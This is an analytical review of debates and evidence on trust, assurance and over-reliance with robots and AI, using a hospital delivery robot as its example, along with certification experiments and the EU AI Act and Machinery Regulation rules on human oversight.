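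Tate therefore has to consider what users think of the machine, and he does. He says that how well people and machines work together often depends directly on "operator trust", and he wants engineers to aim for "appropriate reliance" among operators as well as assurance for the authorities. His proposal would thus replace only some of what people have called "trust".

He also uses "assurance" a little loosely. He describes the 737 Max publicity as an assurance argument aimed at the psychology of public trust, but a relative on board is poor evidence that an aircraft is safe. If assurance includes anything that reassures people, the term is as vague as "trust".

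### The case for keeping trust

Razin and Alexander accept much of this, including Tate's point that different audiences need different evidence. Razin and Tate work at the same institute. The article treats assurance cases as one tool alongside simulation, extensive testing and limits on where a system may operate. But Razin and Alexander think engineers will never be able to establish everything a complex AI system might do, so anyone who uses one has to accept being vulnerable to the rest.

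They also want testers to measure trust repeatedly. Trust takes time to form, so a test on an operator's first day is a poor guide to how that operator will behave after six months. When one function fails, people may also lose trust in functions that work well, which psychologists call contagion. Razin and Alexander suggest starting operators on small, low-risk tasks and handing functions over one at a time, which could limit this loss of trust.

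None of this conflicts with Tate's definition, since testers can't find out whether people use a machine correctly without watching them use it. Planted errors could even show a hospital that its nurses had become careless, without anyone asking about trust, but the hospital would still need to know why. Nurses who think the robot never makes mistakes need to hear about its mistakes. If they know about the mistakes but have no time to check, the ward needs more staff. Asking nurses what they believe is the obvious way to tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to keep measuring trust.

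Razin and Alexander are less convincing about what should happen after failures. They say it is not a fallacy to keep trusting something because one has invested heavily in it, since doing so can express commitment and a willingness to forgive. That is hard to reconcile with calibration, and they warn in the same article that leaders often respond to repeated failures by committing more resources.

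In *The Trust-Safety Divide*, Salehi Fathabadi objects that proofs of safety are of little use to people who can't read them, such as hospital administrators. The paper proposes "computational trust verification", in which engineers would use the same mathematical tools to check a robot's safety and its effect on trust together. In one sketch, an action counts as trustworthy if it is safe in its context, predictable for the task and explainable to someone with the user's level of expertise.

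Salehi Fathabadi writes that proofs "consistently fail" to produce trust in robots, but the evidence given does not show this. It comes from general surveys about AI. In one, only 44 percent of people worldwide were comfortable with businesses using AI. In another, 91 percent of organisations doubted that they were ready to introduce AI safely and responsibly. Neither figure is about robots, or about anything that engineers had proved safe. The paper also describes train operators who override a verified control system, but this example is hypothetical.

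The proposal also conflates proving that a robot's behaviour *justifies* trust with proving that it will *produce* trust. The first is a form of assurance, and a useful one if engineers can also explain the result to users. The second is much harder. Suppose experiments in one hospital showed that 80 percent of people trust a robot that moves predictably. Proving that a robot moves predictably wouldn't prove that any particular nurse would trust it, and the percentage might differ in another hospital. People could also over-trust a robot designed to win their trust. Salehi Fathabadi's formula removes the worst danger by requiring the robot to be safe, but people could still rely on a safe robot that does its job badly.

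### Whether guarantees and certificates change what people do

An experiment with a software adviser gives Salehi Fathabadi some support. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group had a software adviser with no information about its quality. A second had one that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, and a third had one with a mathematical proof that it took customers' preferences into account. A comparison group had a certified human adviser. Participants decided how much money to hand over, and later learned whether the investment had succeeded.

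The certificate and the proof had almost no effect on trust or on the amount people invested, though they did affect how well people felt they understood the adviser. News of success or failure changed trust much more. The median investment was somewhat higher with the verified adviser, but this is weak evidence of an effect. (The abstract also gives medians of €65,000 and €50,000 for people who supposedly had €10,000 to invest, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

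Participants may have had a good reason to ignore the proof. It showed that the software would respect their preferences, but not that it would make money. A proof about something users care about more, such as whether a robot will hit them, might have a larger effect.

Earlier research on labels, also about software and websites, has had mixed results. According to Tausch and colleagues, one study found that seals on shopping sites increased trust, while others found no effect, including a 2024 study of certificates for AI. This may be because a label helps only when people would otherwise think poorly of a system. Still, in one survey, about 71 percent of investors who had used software advisers called credentials very important.

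For robots, the closest evidence comes from pilot studies. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to imagine an unfamiliar robot making each of three requests. Participants said whether they would comply, and then whether they would if they knew that a relevant specialist, such as a fire marshal or security guard, had deployed the robot.

| What the robot asked for | Would comply | Would comply if a specialist had deployed it |
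|---|---|---|
| Follow it during a fire alarm | 94% | 96% |
| Put an identity document on its back | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug another robot's internet cable | 32% | 44% |

Knowing who was responsible for the robot made a modest difference. Each 12-point increase amounts to six people. The paper says that the specialist changed the minds of more than 20 percent of those who had refused each request, but its figures work out to about 16 percent for the identity document and about 18 percent for the cable. Everyone first answered the question without the specialist, so some may have guessed which way their answer was supposed to change.

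This study comes close to separating trust in a robot from trust in the people behind it, because the request stayed the same and only the backer changed. A proper test would need a real robot and a believable way to show who had sent it. One participant said the specialist would increase their confidence, but added that "the robot could be lying". Others suggested that the building's managers could put up signs or send an email in advance, so people wouldn't have to rely on what the robot told them.

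In another pilot study, 50 people rated what the robot might say to support each request. For the fire and the cable, repeating the request got the most top ratings. For the identity document, people preferred background information, such as that the robot had picked them at random for a check. Statistics about past successes didn't come first for any request. Guarantees, such as a claim that unplugging the cable was certain to fix the fault, had the highest average rating in the fire scenario, though not the most top ratings.

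The robot offered no proof of these guarantees. The study therefore measured how persuasive the wording was, and a false guarantee would have scored as well as a true one.

Weerawardhana and colleagues wanted to find out what makes people comply with a robot, but compliance is a risky goal for designers. They suggest that in an emergency it may be expedient to pressure people so that they feel they have no choice. That would help if the robot was pointing to a way out, but it would work equally well if the robot was pointing to a blocked room. Some participants said they would follow the robot in a fire because they didn't know where else to go. A clearly marked exit would help these people more than making the robot more persuasive.

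It is still unclear whether certificates cause over-reliance. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same robot with the same hidden fault, telling only one group that the robot was certified, and comparing how many people in each group catch the fault. The tiny effects in the investment experiment are mildly reassuring, but nurses might take a certificate from their own hospital more seriously than people take one from an imaginary bank. Razin and Alexander also cite research suggesting that signs of transparency can reassure users even when the system isn't transparent, and a certificate might work the same way. If it does, a nurse who hears that a robot is "certified safe" might stop checking labels, even though the certificate covers only collisions.

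Certificates could also reduce under-reliance by giving people a longer record to judge from. The simple estimate for short records puts a robot's success rate at one in three after it fails its first job. If the user also knew that the robot had completed 2,995 test missions without a failure, the same estimate would be 2,996/2,998, or about 99.9 percent. This assumes that the tests resembled the work on the ward and that people would take the record into account. The investment experiment suggests that they may give more weight to what they see happen.

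### Whether certification escapes the profit motive

Razin and Alexander say that companies selling robots generally benefit from as much customer trust as possible, whether or not the robots deserve it. They say Tesla would probably have sold fewer cars if customers' trust had matched what the cars could do.

As evidence of the harm, they cite more than 700 crashes involving automated driving, with a fatality rate eight times the average for crashes of manually driven vehicles. Much of this difference could come from how companies report crashes. Airbags go off in 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. If the automated-driving figures covered only crashes of this kind, and nearly all deaths occurred in them, the fatality rate would look about 5.6 times higher even if the cars were no more dangerous. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on this figure, because a carmaker that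 advertised its system's limitations would probably sell fewer cars.

Certification changes what a company has to do to earn trust. *Trends*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, describes US defence guidebooks that call for much more evidence from makers of autonomous systems. An executive at Forterra, one of these companies, calls this a move from "trust us" to "prove it". He also says the extra cost "creates a moat", because a product that passes will be in demand and one that fails is finished.

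So the company still wants to maximise trust, but it now has to pass a test first, which is an improvement if the test is good. Companies that have passed a weak test have little reason to ask for a better one, and an expensive test can keep out a small competitor with a safer product. A company could also pass a narrow test and advertise the result as if it covered more. Independent testing would help with weak tests, and another executive in the article says that defence staff increasingly observe or run the evaluations themselves. Requiring every certificate to state its limits would help with overbroad advertising.

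The armed forces can also refuse to buy a system until they have seen the evidence. A family buying a car doesn't have that power, and a visitor who meets a robot in a hospital corridor isn't buying anything, so both depend on regulators.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act mentions over-reliance in its rule on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much.

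Awareness is a weak remedy, though, since the driver in the San Antonio crash knew his car's limits. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite error. It protects the power to override a system but doesn't require anyone to check whether people override systems that are right.

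Article 14 will no longer apply directly to many robots. An amending EU regulation that came into force on July 27, 2026 took machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. It also postponed those rules, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 |
| AI Act's high-risk rules for uses on the Act's own list, such as remote biometric identification | December 2, 2027 |
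| AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products under certain other EU laws, no longer including machinery | August 2, 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By August 2, 2028 |

The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, including the ones on human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendments, describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. If the Commission takes all the time it is allowed, the Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without these requirements.

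Even so, the Machinery Regulation already deals with some causes of over-reliance. The text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that goes against the instructions but results from predictable human behaviour. They must remove hazards through design if they can, then add protective measures, and warn users only about the risks that remain. A manufacturer that expects nurses to become careless therefore can't just tell them in the manual to stay alert.

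Under the regulation, manufacturers must also avoid monitoring that requires operators to concentrate for long periods. Uber's test car, which had only one operator, would have done badly by this standard. Where relevant, robots with some autonomy must communicate what they are going to do and why, in a way operators can understand. This could prevent some needless overrides and some over-reliance.

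Mobile robots that work without a constant operator must perform their safety functions by themselves, even when someone supervises them remotely. Any supervisory function the regulation requires must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations, and the robot must not be able to run while that function is off. But the supervisor may not pay attention to the alerts. Requiring the robot to protect people by itself is the better safeguard, because it works whatever the supervisor believes about the robot.

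### Who needs what

For most purposes, regulators and buyers do not need to trust the robot itself, because they have time to examine evidence before they decide. A nurse with a drawer of medicine in front of her has only a few seconds, so she will act on what she already believes about the robot. Her assurance has to come from training, experience and clear signals, and the hospital has to check whether these have worked. Bystanders have the least information and may not know there is a decision to make. The table applies Tate's approach to the hospital's delivery robot.

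| Who | What they need to know | Useful evidence | How confident they need to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether the robot could seriously injure anyone, even if people misuse it in predictable ways | A safety case that independent reviewers have checked, and incident reports | Very confident, because patients and visitors didn't choose the risk |
| Buyer | Whether the robot is worth its price on these wards, with these staff | A trial on the wards that counts both missed errors and needless rejections | Confident enough to justify the cost, and more so where a failure could harm a patient |
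| Operator | Whether to rely on the robot for this delivery, and what to check | Training, practice, the robot's record at this task and accurate warnings | Confident enough to choose between the robot and doing the job by hand |
| Bystander | Whether the robot will stop, and who is responsible for it | Signs, predictable movements and a named contact | Their safety shouldn't depend on it, because the robot should stop even for someone who misjudges it |
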